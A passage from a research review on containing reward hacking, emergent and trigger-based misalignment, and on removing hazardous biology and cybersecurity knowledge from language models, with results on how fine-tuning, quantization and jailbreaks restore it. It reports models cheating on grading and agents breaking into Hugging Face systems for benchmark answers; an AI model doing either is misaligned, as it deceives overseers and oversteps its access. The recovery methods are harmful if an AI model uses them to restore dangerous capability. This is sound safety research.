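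Ward and colleagues also adapted the method to Qwen3-32B, which they trained on recordings of stronger models doing coding tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and a fifth of those were labelled as such. The researchers gave the models 99 new tasks and told them to look for ways around the grading. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered recordings each cheated about 30% of the time. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks honestly as the filtered model.

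GRAFT's zero cheating rate is impressive, but it means the model ignored an instruction that developers may want it to follow when they check their own tests for loopholes. Without that instruction, GRAFT had no clear advantage. Most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of the tasks, and a model trained the same way but without routing solved more tasks. Each method had only one training run.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

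GRAFT belongs to a family of methods that bring out a bad behaviour during training so that training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. The simplest is inoculation prompting, which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned models on programs written to pass one visible test and fail on everything else. They added an instruction to each training prompt asking for that kind of program, then left it out when they used the models. These models cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than models trained without the instruction.

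In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. They argue that the instruction already leads the model to predict Spanish, so fitting the Spanish answers requires little change to the weights.

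The method depends on finding a prompt that works. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which brought out the behaviour more strongly before training usually suppressed it better after it. In one experiment, however, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit. Results also vary between teams. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) introduced a number puzzle on which an inoculation prompt almost eliminated cheating. Ward and colleagues later tried several prompts on the same puzzle, and their best one reduced cheating without eliminating it.

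Preventative steering replaces the prompt with a change to the network's internal activity. The researcher averages the activity h on answers that show the trait, subtracts the average on answers that show its opposite, and adds the resulting vector v at one layer during fine-tuning:

h′ = h + ε · v

Here ε sets the strength, and the researcher removes the vector after training. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared inoculation prompting with steering on data full of malicious advice. An unprotected model scored 92 out of 100 for "evil", against 32 with inoculation prompting and 38 with steering. Stronger settings of either method nearly eliminated the trait, but they also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals, a harmless habit in the same data. Steering did much better when the model was already malicious before training.

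Steering can change more than its target. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B while fine-tuning it on answers full of invented facts. At the highest steering strength, the model still scored 77% for making things up, but the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72% to 4%. The fine-tuning data itself had apparently weakened the model's refusals. When they steered a Llama model against flattery, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8% to 12%.

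### Inoculation adapters

An adapter can bring out a behaviour that no prompt can. In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed an early method of isolating bad behaviour, in which a set of harmful parameters is active during fine-tuning and switched off when the model is used. Riché and colleagues developed the idea into the inoculation adapter. They train a LoRA on the bad trait, then freeze it and keep it attached only while a second LoRA learns the task.

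In one experiment, the task data were reckless recommendations about extreme sports, written in French. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French, but training on such advice can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 general conversations whose answers had been rewritten to be malicious. The final model showed less emergent misalignment than one trained with inoculation prompting, and it answered in French about as often.

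In one experiment, every training answer was in French, but with the first letter of each word shifted forward by seven places, the next by eight, and so on, so that *chat* became *jpjd*. Inoculation prompting failed because the model couldn't write this cipher when prompted to. With an adapter that had already learned the cipher, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although it saw no ordinary French words during this training.

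Across nine such experiments, with models from five families, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed bad traits strongly but lost more of the wanted traits than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. One of the gated versions kept about as much of the wanted traits as steering and suppressed the bad ones more. The other, which also adjusted the task adapter, kept nearly all of the wanted traits but suppressed the bad ones only about as well as steering.

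The confidence intervals on these averages are wide, and Riché and colleagues say the size of the improvement is uncertain. They also designed three of the nine experiments around traits that prompts can't bring out, which puts inoculation prompting at a disadvantage in the average. The evidence that the adapter's content matters is better. A frozen adapter filled with random numbers gave no protection, and one trained on an unrelated trait gave much less than one trained on the matching trait.

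Inoculation adapters need no monitor during the main training, but the developer has to know the bad trait in advance and have examples of it. GRAFT learns the trait as it appears, which suits reinforcement learning, where nobody may know beforehand how a model will cheat, but it needs a monitor that detects some of the cheating. In the Qwen3-32B experiment, GRAFT did better than an inoculation adapter, though each method was again run only once.

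### Better monitors may be enough

Penalties don't always backfire. Wong and colleagues improved their monitors by flagging more attempts, using a stronger judge and including easier problems. On medical questions, the model then agreed with patients' wrong guesses no more often than a model trained without the faulty reward. On short biographies, the improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts, but an improved probe barely helped.

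Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, got even better results with a monitor that reads the model's internal activity. They trained the monitor on GPT-OSS-20B before the model learned to cheat, using examples written by another model, then froze it and used it to reduce rewards during training. Cheating stayed near zero in all three runs, even when they doubled the length of training, and the model solved more problems without cheating than an unmonitored one did. A much simpler probe worked about as well.

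These results weaken the general argument for GRAFT. Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties fail, and they did not measure how often penalties fail in practice. However, the researchers in all these studies knew which kinds of cheating to look for when they checked the final model. A company training a new model may not, and then it can't easily tell a successful penalty from one that has hidden the problem. Ward and colleagues point out that a developer can use some monitors for penalties and others for routing. It seems sensible to do this and to base penalties only on monitors whose mistakes are hard to exploit.

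### Anchors, scale and training a harmful part

GRAFT's anchor environment may not need to be free of loopholes. If it did, that would be a serious weakness, because a developer who knew which tasks were free of loopholes could just train on those. Most of the toy experiments used the original task with a penalty on flagged answers as the anchor, and the Qwen3-32B experiment used a random 1% of the unlabelled recordings, many of which contained cheating. GRAFT worked about as well without an anchor on the number puzzle, but on the toy tasks, leaving it out reduced task performance to near zero in two cases and below the starting level in a third. An imperfect anchor is riskier in reinforcement learning, because training will make any cheating that the anchor environment rewards more common. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that people can check properly.

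The experiments also differ greatly from how companies train their best models. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, each attempt was a single answer, and the monitors were simple rules. A language model used as a judge makes less predictable mistakes, and nobody has yet tested GRAFT with one. GRAFT adds little computation, so the extra computation shouldn't prevent a larger test.

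GRAFT trains a harmful component on purpose, which some people will object to, but the model would have learned to cheat anyway, and the method changes where it learns this. However, the developer has to run the full model, including the forget adapter, throughout training. This is harmless when the task is a number puzzle but could be dangerous when the model is an agent that can use a computer. Wong and colleagues mention an incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face to get a benchmark's answers. A developer using GRAFT on such agents would need stronger containment than one whose penalties for cheating had worked.

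The habit can also spread beyond the training task. On a different set of programming problems, Ward and colleagues' full model cheated on about 40% of attempts, compared with 12% for the original model. The full model mostly cheated by writing the expected answers straight into the program, which isn't possible in the number puzzle. Removing the forget adapter lowered the rate to 10%.

### Whether to keep the discarded adapter

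The most practical reason to keep a harmful adapter is to reuse it. Riché and colleagues found that adapters trained on unrelated conversations worked about as well as ones trained on questions from the task itself. A company could therefore make one adapter for flattery and attach it whenever it fine-tunes the same base model. Losing the adapter would matter little, since about 5,000 examples are enough to train another.

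GRAFT's forget adapter is harder to reuse because it was trained alongside one particular retain adapter. A developer who expects to resume training might keep the forget adapter so that it could absorb further cheating, but nobody has tested this. It may also contain some of the skill the developer wanted, because unflagged attempts update both adapters. Apart from these, the main reason to keep it is to study how the model cheats.

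A thief would gain little from either adapter if it held only a bad behaviour, since anyone with an open-weight model and a few thousand examples can train a similar one. But the cipher experiment shows that an inoculation adapter can also hold a new capability. If a developer used one to keep virology out of the shared weights, the leftover adapter would be a virology module, and the developer would have to guard or destroy it like any other.

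## How much of the capability stays behind in the shared weights

Locking up or destroying a virology module does little good if the rest of the network has also learned virology. The public model still contains that part of the knowledge when the module is removed, even before anyone trains the model further.

### Measuring leakage

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage in an experiment where they knew the correct label for every text. They had a language model translate a large collection of English children's stories into Spanish, then trained a model with 64 million parameters on both versions, treating Spanish as the forget data. They withheld the labels from some Spanish stories, as if a classifier had missed them. Labelled Spanish stories could update only the module and the table of numbers that represents each token, while unlabelled ones could update the whole model.

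They define leakage by comparison with ordinary training:

leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

To find the first number, they trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded each model's loss on Spanish. Then they deleted the module from their own model, measured the remaining model's loss on Spanish, and worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would need in training to reach the same loss.

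In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After ablation, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns in the ordinary way from whatever the filter misses.

Leakage in this model stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more. The drop in leakage with size is encouraging, especially since the module had the same number of hidden units in every model and so made up a smaller share of the larger ones. But the larger models also trained on more text, and even the largest was tiny by current standards.

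The figures may also be somewhat too low. Deleting a module can leave a model that gives unreasonably low probabilities to Spanish words, which makes its loss higher than its knowledge of Spanish would justify. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other experiments, but not when they measured leakage, because they wanted a simple comparison across model sizes. They didn't correct the ordinary models either, but those models hadn't had a module deleted.

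Even a low rate can matter if a company fails to label a lot of text. Suppose the 0.7% rate held for virology and the company missed 40 million tokens of it. The shared weights would learn about as much as they would from ordinary training on 270,000 tokens, or 27 papers of 10,000 tokens each. The danger would depend on what those papers contain, and Shilov and colleagues warn that the largest models may learn a lot from very few examples.

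### Absorption

Nothing in the training procedure stopped the unlabelled stories from teaching the shared weights Spanish. Cloud and colleagues had earlier conjectured that a module would also learn from unlabelled examples of its subject, an effect they called absorption. Suppose labelled stories have already taught the module some Spanish. When an unlabelled Spanish story comes up, the whole network is active, and the module contributes much of the prediction. Changing the module then has a large effect on the loss, so the module gets a large update and becomes better at Spanish, which leaves less error for the shared weights to correct.

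Shilov and colleagues looked for this effect in a model that they had trained with every label correct. They gave it new stories with all the masks off and calculated how strongly each story would change the weights, relative to the size of those weights:

relative update = ‖gradient‖ ÷ ‖weights‖

Spanish stories produced larger relative updates in the module than in the shared weights, and English stories did the opposite. The module also got much larger updates from Spanish than from English. Both results are consistent with absorption.

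The results for the shared weights are harder to explain. Spanish stories changed these weights almost as strongly as English stories did, yet the leakage figures imply that the weights learned very little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, because updates can add up or cancel out, and the measurement they used can't distinguish the two. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. A model trained with perfect labels also doesn't show how absorption starts when many labels are missing from the beginning.

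Roland and colleagues found a similar advantage on real subjects in their experiment on 400-million-parameter models with half of the labels missing. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM ran it through the core and all four modules and updated all of them. The table shows compute ratios with every module or adapter off.

| Method, half the labels missing | General text | Restricted subjects |
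| --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.99 | 0.85 |

LoRA did no better than filtering because its base model is a filtered model, which has already learned from the unlabelled virology papers by the time the adapters are added. GRAM's modules were present from the start of training. GRAM's result is impressive because its shared weights could learn from all of the unlabelled papers and about half of the labelled batches.

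To get this result, Roland and colleagues had to cut each module from 10% to 1.25% of the width of an ordinary model's MLP and make the core slightly narrower, so the figure of 0.60 isn't directly comparable with their results for fully labelled data. They also describe absorption as a hypothesis they have not tested directly.

### Labels that are missing for a reason

In both experiments, the researchers hid labels without regard to what the text said. A real classifier's mistakes usually follow a pattern. It might miss most papers that use an older name for a virus, which would leave the module few labelled examples of such papers to learn from.

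The cheating experiments of Ward and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the misses are random, since GRAFT worked much better when the monitor missed cases at random than when it couldn't detect the main form of cheating. A developer who wants to rely on absorption should therefore worry less about what share of virology a classifier misses than about whether it misses a whole kind of virology.

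The best evidence on realistic labels comes from Shilov and colleagues, who used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to give each article a single topic. As a result, a good deal of biology remained in articles labelled as medicine or chemistry. After ablation, their standard model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute. The figure was 5% for a model trained with the biology articles filtered out, and 4% for one trained with the medicine, chemistry and environment articles filtered out as well.

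The module had apparently absorbed some biology from articles with other labels. Shilov and colleagues found that the loss had risen moderately across many biology tokens, rather than enormously on a few, which suggests that damage to the model didn't cause the result. They found much the same pattern when they removed articles on military subjects instead.

### Knowledge that a finished model already has

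Absorption requires a module in place while the model learns. REX starts with a finished model and separates the capability much less completely. The table shows the models' WMDP accuracy before any changes, after removing the experts, after the RMU cleanup alone, and after both.

| Model and subject | Original | Experts removed | Cleanup alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 62.9% | 41.6% | 32.4% |
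| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 64.3% | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 45.1% | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 48.1% | 30.9% | 29.4% |

After the experts were removed, but before the cleanup, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 kept about two-thirds of their margin over guessing on hazardous biology, and Gemma 4 kept more than four-fifths. Between 60% and 81% of the total fall in the biology scores came with the cleanup. When Jin and colleagues applied only the cleanup to the original models, it produced most of the full method's reduction in scores. The full method, which also moves and removes the experts, lowered the biology scores by a further 4 to 15 points and the cybersecurity scores by less than 5.

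Jin and colleagues also tried a simpler version of REX on Intern-S2 that only restricted which experts the hazardous text could update. Removing the new experts left a biology score of 68.4%, compared with 64.3% for the full method. Restricting where new learning goes does little to remove knowledge the model already stores in other weights.

A low score after unlearning can also be misleading, even if nobody retrains the model. Diamant and colleagues used jailbreaks on unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B. The original model scored 69% on hazardous biology. SimNPO, which trains a model to make hazardous text less probable, reduced the score to 26%, but the most effective jailbreak raised it to 60%.

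RMU held up much better. The score rose only from 25% to 28% on Llama, where RMU had badly damaged the model, and from 32% to 36% on Zephyr-7B, where general knowledge was nearly intact. REX's cleanup uses RMU, so its public models may resist prompting fairly well. But the knowledge would still be in the weights, where someone might recover it by other means.

### What else the model loses

REX also removed some harmless knowledge. In the three biology experiments on Qwen3.5, the biology and health subjects that declined most make up 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decline on the benchmark. In the cybersecurity experiments, computer science accuracy similarly fell by 15 to 23 points.

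When Jin and colleagues applied only the cleanup to Intern-S2, its accuracy in biology and health fell from 88.7% to 85.8%. It fell to 68.2% when they also removed the experts. They take this as a sign that the cleanup alone suppresses answers to the hazardous questions, while REX also removes the surrounding knowledge. They may be right, but losing that knowledge is a serious drawback for a medical student using the public model.

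RMU damaged safe knowledge closely related to hazardous cybersecurity about as much as it did in biology. Zephyr's accuracy fell from 96% to 46% on safe cybersecurity questions that Diamant and colleagues had a human expert check. In biology, SimNPO preserved the most safe knowledge of the five methods they tried, leaving Zephyr with 67% accuracy on safe questions, but it also left the highest score on hazardous questions, 46%.

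### Subjects without a clean boundary

Researchers call this problem entanglement, and it has two causes. The first is that a network may store unrelated facts in the same weights, which a module can help prevent if it is built in from the start. The second is that a single fact may have both beneficial and harmful uses. For example, knowledge of viral surface proteins can help people design vaccines or plan attacks. Storing that knowledge in the module prevents the public model from helping with vaccines, but leaving it in the shared weights lets the model help with attacks. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases a clean separation may be impossible with any method.

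Filtering gives a rough idea of how much of the problem comes from the subjects themselves, because it doesn't depend on where a network stores knowledge. Shilov and colleagues found a 7% penalty in neighbouring subjects after filtering out only the biology articles, which suggests that some of what a model knows about medicine comes from reading about biology.

The 38% penalty with their module was much larger. Absorption may be partly responsible, since a module that draws in unlabelled biology will probably draw in some medicine too. If so, the same effect that makes up for missing labels also removes useful knowledge from the public model.

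General skills may be harder still to separate. Finding a security flaw requires some knowledge of common types of flaw, but mostly the ability to read code and notice what is wrong with it, which a model learns from all the code it sees. When Roland and colleagues switched off a module, the loss rose mainly on a small set of tokens specific to its subject, which suggests that modules hold specialised terms and facts more than ways of reasoning. None of these experiments tried to isolate a skill such as finding bugs or planning an experiment, and it isn't obvious what the forget data for such a skill would be.

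### Bad habits that return on cue

An unwanted behaviour can seem gone because the tests don't include the situations that trigger it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied models that had become broadly malicious after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. The researchers tried three common remedies: diluting the bad data with harmless data, fine-tuning afterwards on examples of good behaviour, and inoculation prompting.

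With each remedy, a model could pass the standard tests and still become malicious when the context contained a certain trigger. It was then as broadly malicious as a model without any remedy. The triggers are hard to predict, so a developer can't test them all.

None of these remedies removes any part of the network. An inoculation adapter is removed, which may be why the plain version added no triggers in tests by Riché and colleagues. They asked 48 standard questions, 40 times each, with system prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt or the training data but didn't ask for bad behaviour. Some prompts negated the inoculation prompt. Others copied its sentence structure, mentioned good and evil in a harmless way, or told the model it worked at an adventure sports shop, since some of the training data was about extreme sports.

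All four kinds of prompt could bring out the bad behaviour after inoculation prompting. The adapter version that gated only the frozen adapter added weak triggers in one experiment, and the version that also gated the task adapter added clear triggers in two. Even the clear triggers were much weaker than those left by inoculation prompting.

Riché and colleagues also used an automated auditor to look for triggers they hadn't thought of. The auditor held 20 conversations with each model. The researchers then collected the 50 prompts that drew the most harmful answers from each model and tried the whole collection on every model. Models trained with the plain adapter, or with the simpler gated version, were not significantly more malicious than the original model on these prompts. The researchers call this weak evidence, which seems right, because a trigger can be as specific as a date or a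 file format.

The absence of triggers may not mean the habit is completely gone. The control adapter trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced the wanted trait as well as the bad one. Riché and colleagues suspect the models had learned to show both traits only when that adapter was attached. Some of the apparent removal could therefore be a habit that remains in the weights but appears only with the adapter.

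Ward and colleagues measured the zero cheating rate for Qwen3-32B with a simpler check, in which they told the model to look for ways around the grading. A direct request is the most obvious trigger, so this result provides little evidence about less obvious ones.

### Which kinds of content separate well

Spanish is close to an ideal capability to separate. It has many words of its own, a classifier can recognise it easily, and nothing in an English children's story depends on it. Lisp code and nuclear physics are probably the next easiest. Virology is harder because medicine needs many of the same facts, and cybersecurity may be harder still because so much of it is coding skill. A habit such as writing fake tests can separate well if the monitor catches its main form and the developer can give the model examples of the same task done without the habit.

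When a module is added seems to matter at least as much as which subject is being removed. The cleanest results come from models that had a module throughout pretraining, but those in the missing-label experiments had only 64 to 400 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues judged their models too small for WMDP to be informative, and both teams measured loss on stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. REX's models had 26 to 35 billion parameters and could answer WMDP questions well, but they had learned the subject before the new experts were added.

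The gap between these results could therefore come from the size of the models, the test or the timing. Timing is the most likely explanation, because leakage fell as the models got larger in the Spanish experiments and there is a clear reason why a module added late can't absorb much. To test this, someone would have to pretrain a model of several billion parameters with a virology module, withhold the labels from one whole kind of virology paper, and then ask the public model questions that only those papers answer.

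## Whether removal survives further training

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further. If a little fine-tuning restores virology knowledge that a developer tried to overwrite, the developer has unknowingly released that knowledge, and would have been safer keeping it in a module with restricted access. Fine-tuning might also restore the knowledge in a public model whose module was removed, whether the developer deleted the module or stored it.

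If a model is fine-tuned on virology papers after its virology knowledge has been removed, a good score on a virology test may come from the papers rather than from knowledge left in the weights. Researchers check for this either by testing the model on facts that the papers don't contain, or by comparing its score with that of a model that never learned virology and was fine-tuned on the same papers.

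### Facts that the attacker never supplied

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested facts that nobody could guess from one another, such as the years in which 20th-century events took place. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn a whole set of such facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on another 157. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help with the next, so correct answers on the 157 had to come from what was still in the weights. They measured

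recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on the 157 after retraining ÷ original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method tested, including RMU, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. That figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing scores 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scored 70%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. That is about four-fifths of the original margin over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still be recovered.

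Deeb and Roger also give a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the training data had reflected that. If a model has truly lost the date, its weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A model can refuse to give the date, or get it wrong every time, and still fail this test.

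### Newer unlearning methods

Many researchers now report relearning tests for their own methods, often on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The method in *BLADE* (2026) ranked first of eight on one of TOFU's forgetting tasks, but a single training pass through the data to be forgotten weakened both it and PDU, another recent method. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than three older ones, but not as well as retraining without the data.

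Both results may overstate how well removal works. In TOFU, a model learns about fictitious authors through fine-tuning shortly before it has to forget them. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that such facts are easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining, which is where models learn virology.

A model may also resist relearning because unlearning damaged it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning tests on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. After a modest amount of training, the RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions, and a variant of RMU regained 30. Some other versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had ruined the whole model. A developer who reports that a model can't relearn virology therefore also needs to show that its other abilities are intact.

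An attacker can sometimes restore erased knowledge without virology papers, or without any training at all. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data that contains none of the forgotten content can bring that content back. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory and is routinely used to run models on cheaper hardware. Unlearning often changes the weights so slightly that rounding wipes out the change. On Llama-3.1-8B, quantization restored 86% of the facts suppressed by gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forget data less probable, and 59% of those suppressed by RMU.

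Only 4% of the facts removed by one method, PALU, came back after rounding, but PALU had halved the model's score on a reasoning test. Qian and colleagues tested six methods on three models and found none that removed facts thoroughly, prevented their recovery and left reasoning intact. The facts came from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, so the exact percentages may not apply to virology.

### Why overwriting is easy to undo

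RMU scrambles activations in much the same way for every virology text, and the facts may remain in the model. Training that reverses the scrambling for some facts therefore tends to reverse it for the rest, which would explain how training on 628 facts could restore access to others.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the text it was meant to unlearn. A few main directions accounted for most of the variation in these activations. The main directions reflect what texts on a subject have in common, while the many minor ones carry details of particular texts. Unlearning had mostly shifted the activations along the main directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that shift.

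They also derived an approximate formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

Here σₖ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps, and c is a constant. If training reverses 95% of the change along a main direction, the same training reverses only about 3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation treats training as roughly linear, so it offers an explanation rather than a guarantee.

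To remedy this, Xiao and colleagues remove the main directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that unlearning has to work on the minor ones. They call this minor component unlearning (MCU). They tested it as Deeb and Roger did, retraining on some of the hazardous questions and testing on others. The table shows some of the biology results. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of the MLPs away from their original values, and CIR is an earlier technique that removes the main directions from the gradients.

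| Method | Hazardous biology after unlearning | After relearning | General knowledge (MMLU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The last row is impressive because the score stayed close to guessing and the model lost almost no general knowledge. MCU contributed only a small part of this result. MLP Breaking with CIR was already fairly robust without it, and MCU barely helped plain RMU. It mattered more on cybersecurity, where it cut the post-relearning score from 37.2% to 31.6%.

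So overwriting does not always fail. But the attack used at most several hundred questions, and an attacker who wants a model's help with virology can collect far more text than that. By comparison, researchers have tested filtered models against millions of tokens.

### Filtered models and modules built in from the start

Shilov and colleagues used the second approach and gave the same data to models that had never learned the subject. They fine-tuned each of their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. The table shows how much biology text each model needed.

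| How biology was removed | Biology tokens needed |
| --- | --- |
| Overwritten with RMU | 13 million |
| Biology articles filtered out | 85 million |
| Biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles filtered out | 92 million |
| Module removed (SGTM) | 92 million |

The original training data had about 137 million tokens of labelled biology. The RMU model needed about a tenth of that amount to regain all its lost ability in biology, while the SGTM model needed two-thirds, which is closer to learning the subject again than to recovering knowledge it still had.

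SGTM's figure may partly reflect its slightly weaker general performance. To check, Shilov and colleagues stopped training filtered models early, when they were equally weak on general topics, and fine-tuned those too. In this comparison, SGTM was about level in the later stages of relearning with the model whose training data excluded only the biology articles. That is still a good result, since SGTM had trained on all the biology excluded from the filtered model's data.

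Roland and colleagues did much less fine-tuning. On the children's stories, they trained each model on 128 extracts from each removed topic, about 33,000 tokens. The table shows compute ratios on the removed topics, so lower values are better.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
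| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.69 | 0.77 |

MaxEnt removed less of the capability to begin with, and further training then closed about nine-tenths of the gap to an ordinary model. With filtering and GRAM, it closed about two-fifths. Some recovery is unavoidable, because even a model that has never seen a story about deadlines learns something from training on 128 of them.

The pattern was the same on virology and the other realistic subjects. At 800 million parameters, fine-tuning on about half a million tokens per subject mostly reversed MaxEnt, while filtering, LoRA and GRAM resisted it well. With those three methods, larger models recovered less of the removed capability. However, the fine-tuning sample stayed the same size as models and their training data grew, so it was a shrinking fraction of an ordinary model's training data. An attacker wouldn't necessarily keep the sample fixed.

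Half a million tokens is also not much, perhaps 50 papers of 10,000 tokens each. Roland and colleagues describe an attacker with this much data as limited, and expect that one with much more data or computing power could partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

Ghosal and colleagues ran a similar test with the Harry Potter books, fine-tuning on some of the text and measuring loss on the rest. An ordinary model that had unlearned the books with NPO, which also makes forget data less probable, recovered within ten training steps. NULLs, with the books' neurons switched off, relearned at about the same rate as a model that had never seen the books. But before an open release, the developer would have to set those neurons to zero, or an attacker could switch them back on without any training.

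In all three experiments, removing a module worked about as well as never training the shared weights on the subject. Deleting a module takes its facts out of the public weights, so an attacker has to teach the model each of them again. Anything that leaked into the shared weights makes this easier. On the stories, GRAM's compute ratio after fine-tuning was 0.78 when batches about the removed topics never updated the shared weights. It rose to 0.97, nearly as bad as MaxEnt, when Roland and colleagues let the shared weights learn from every such batch.

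### REX with and without its experts

Jin and colleagues describe REX as the only method they tested whose removal survives later fine-tuning. They fine-tuned every model on the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction-following examples. On Qwen3.5, the RMU model's hazardous biology score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, almost back to the original 83.2%. The REX model's score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%.

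However, REX had its removable experts attached during this training, and when Jin and colleagues removed them, the model lost much of what it had learned or recovered. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the experts. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the public model without them, its score rose to 63.0%.

| Model and subject | REX before | REX, experts attached, then removed | REX public model alone | RMU before | RMU after |
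| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5, biology | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% | 29.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2% | 27.3% | 35.9% | 27.5% | 40.6% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3% | 29.8% | 35.9% | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4% | 34.0% | 35.7% | 26.8% | 35.7% |

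The column for the public model alone is the closest to what an outside user would do. In that column, REX still beats RMU on biology, keeping between a third and a half of the original removal, while RMU keeps between 3% and 36%. REX loses this advantage on cybersecurity with Gemma 4.

Jin and colleagues had removed the life-science material from these examples, and the original Qwen3.5 gained less than a point on hazardous biology from the same training. So the knowledge behind most of the 30 points that the public model regained must already have been in its weights, where the RMU cleanup had hidden it. An attacker who trained the model on virology papers instead would probably recover more.

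Training with the experts attached is still worthwhile, because every developer has to post-train a model before releasing it, and this method left the Qwen3.5 biology score 20 points lower than training without them. But it protects the model only from the developer's own training. Users who fine-tune the model after release do so without the experts, so the 42.8% figure applies only to the model as released.

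Because REX adds its experts late, it separates knowledge less completely than SGTM or GRAM, and it probably resists relearning less well too. A developer who plans an open release and can afford to pretrain again therefore has good reason to filter the data or build in a module from the start.

### What removal cannot prevent

With enough data, every model in Shilov and colleagues' experiment fully regained the capability. Removal makes a capability harder to regain, and how much that matters depends on the attacker. Anyone could collect 50 virology papers in an afternoon, but many would-be attackers lack the money and skill to assemble tens of millions of tokens of good material and train a large model on them without ruining it. A well-funded group could do it, though such a group may have less need of the model's help.

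An attacker can also put the papers in the prompt instead of training the model on them. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be about as vulnerable to this as filtering is, and regard removal as one layer of protection among several. Removal protects less against this attack as models get better at using long, technical documents they weren't trained on.

A very capable model might not need the documents. On LessWrong, where Roland and colleagues posted their results, the reply to this worry cited both prompt monitoring and cost. A model that first has to read millions of tokens of virology is more expensive to misuse than one that already knows it, so removing the knowledge should never leave the developer worse off.

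The reply is convincing for a company that keeps its weights private. When the weights are public, only the argument about cost remains, and it weakens as computation gets cheaper.

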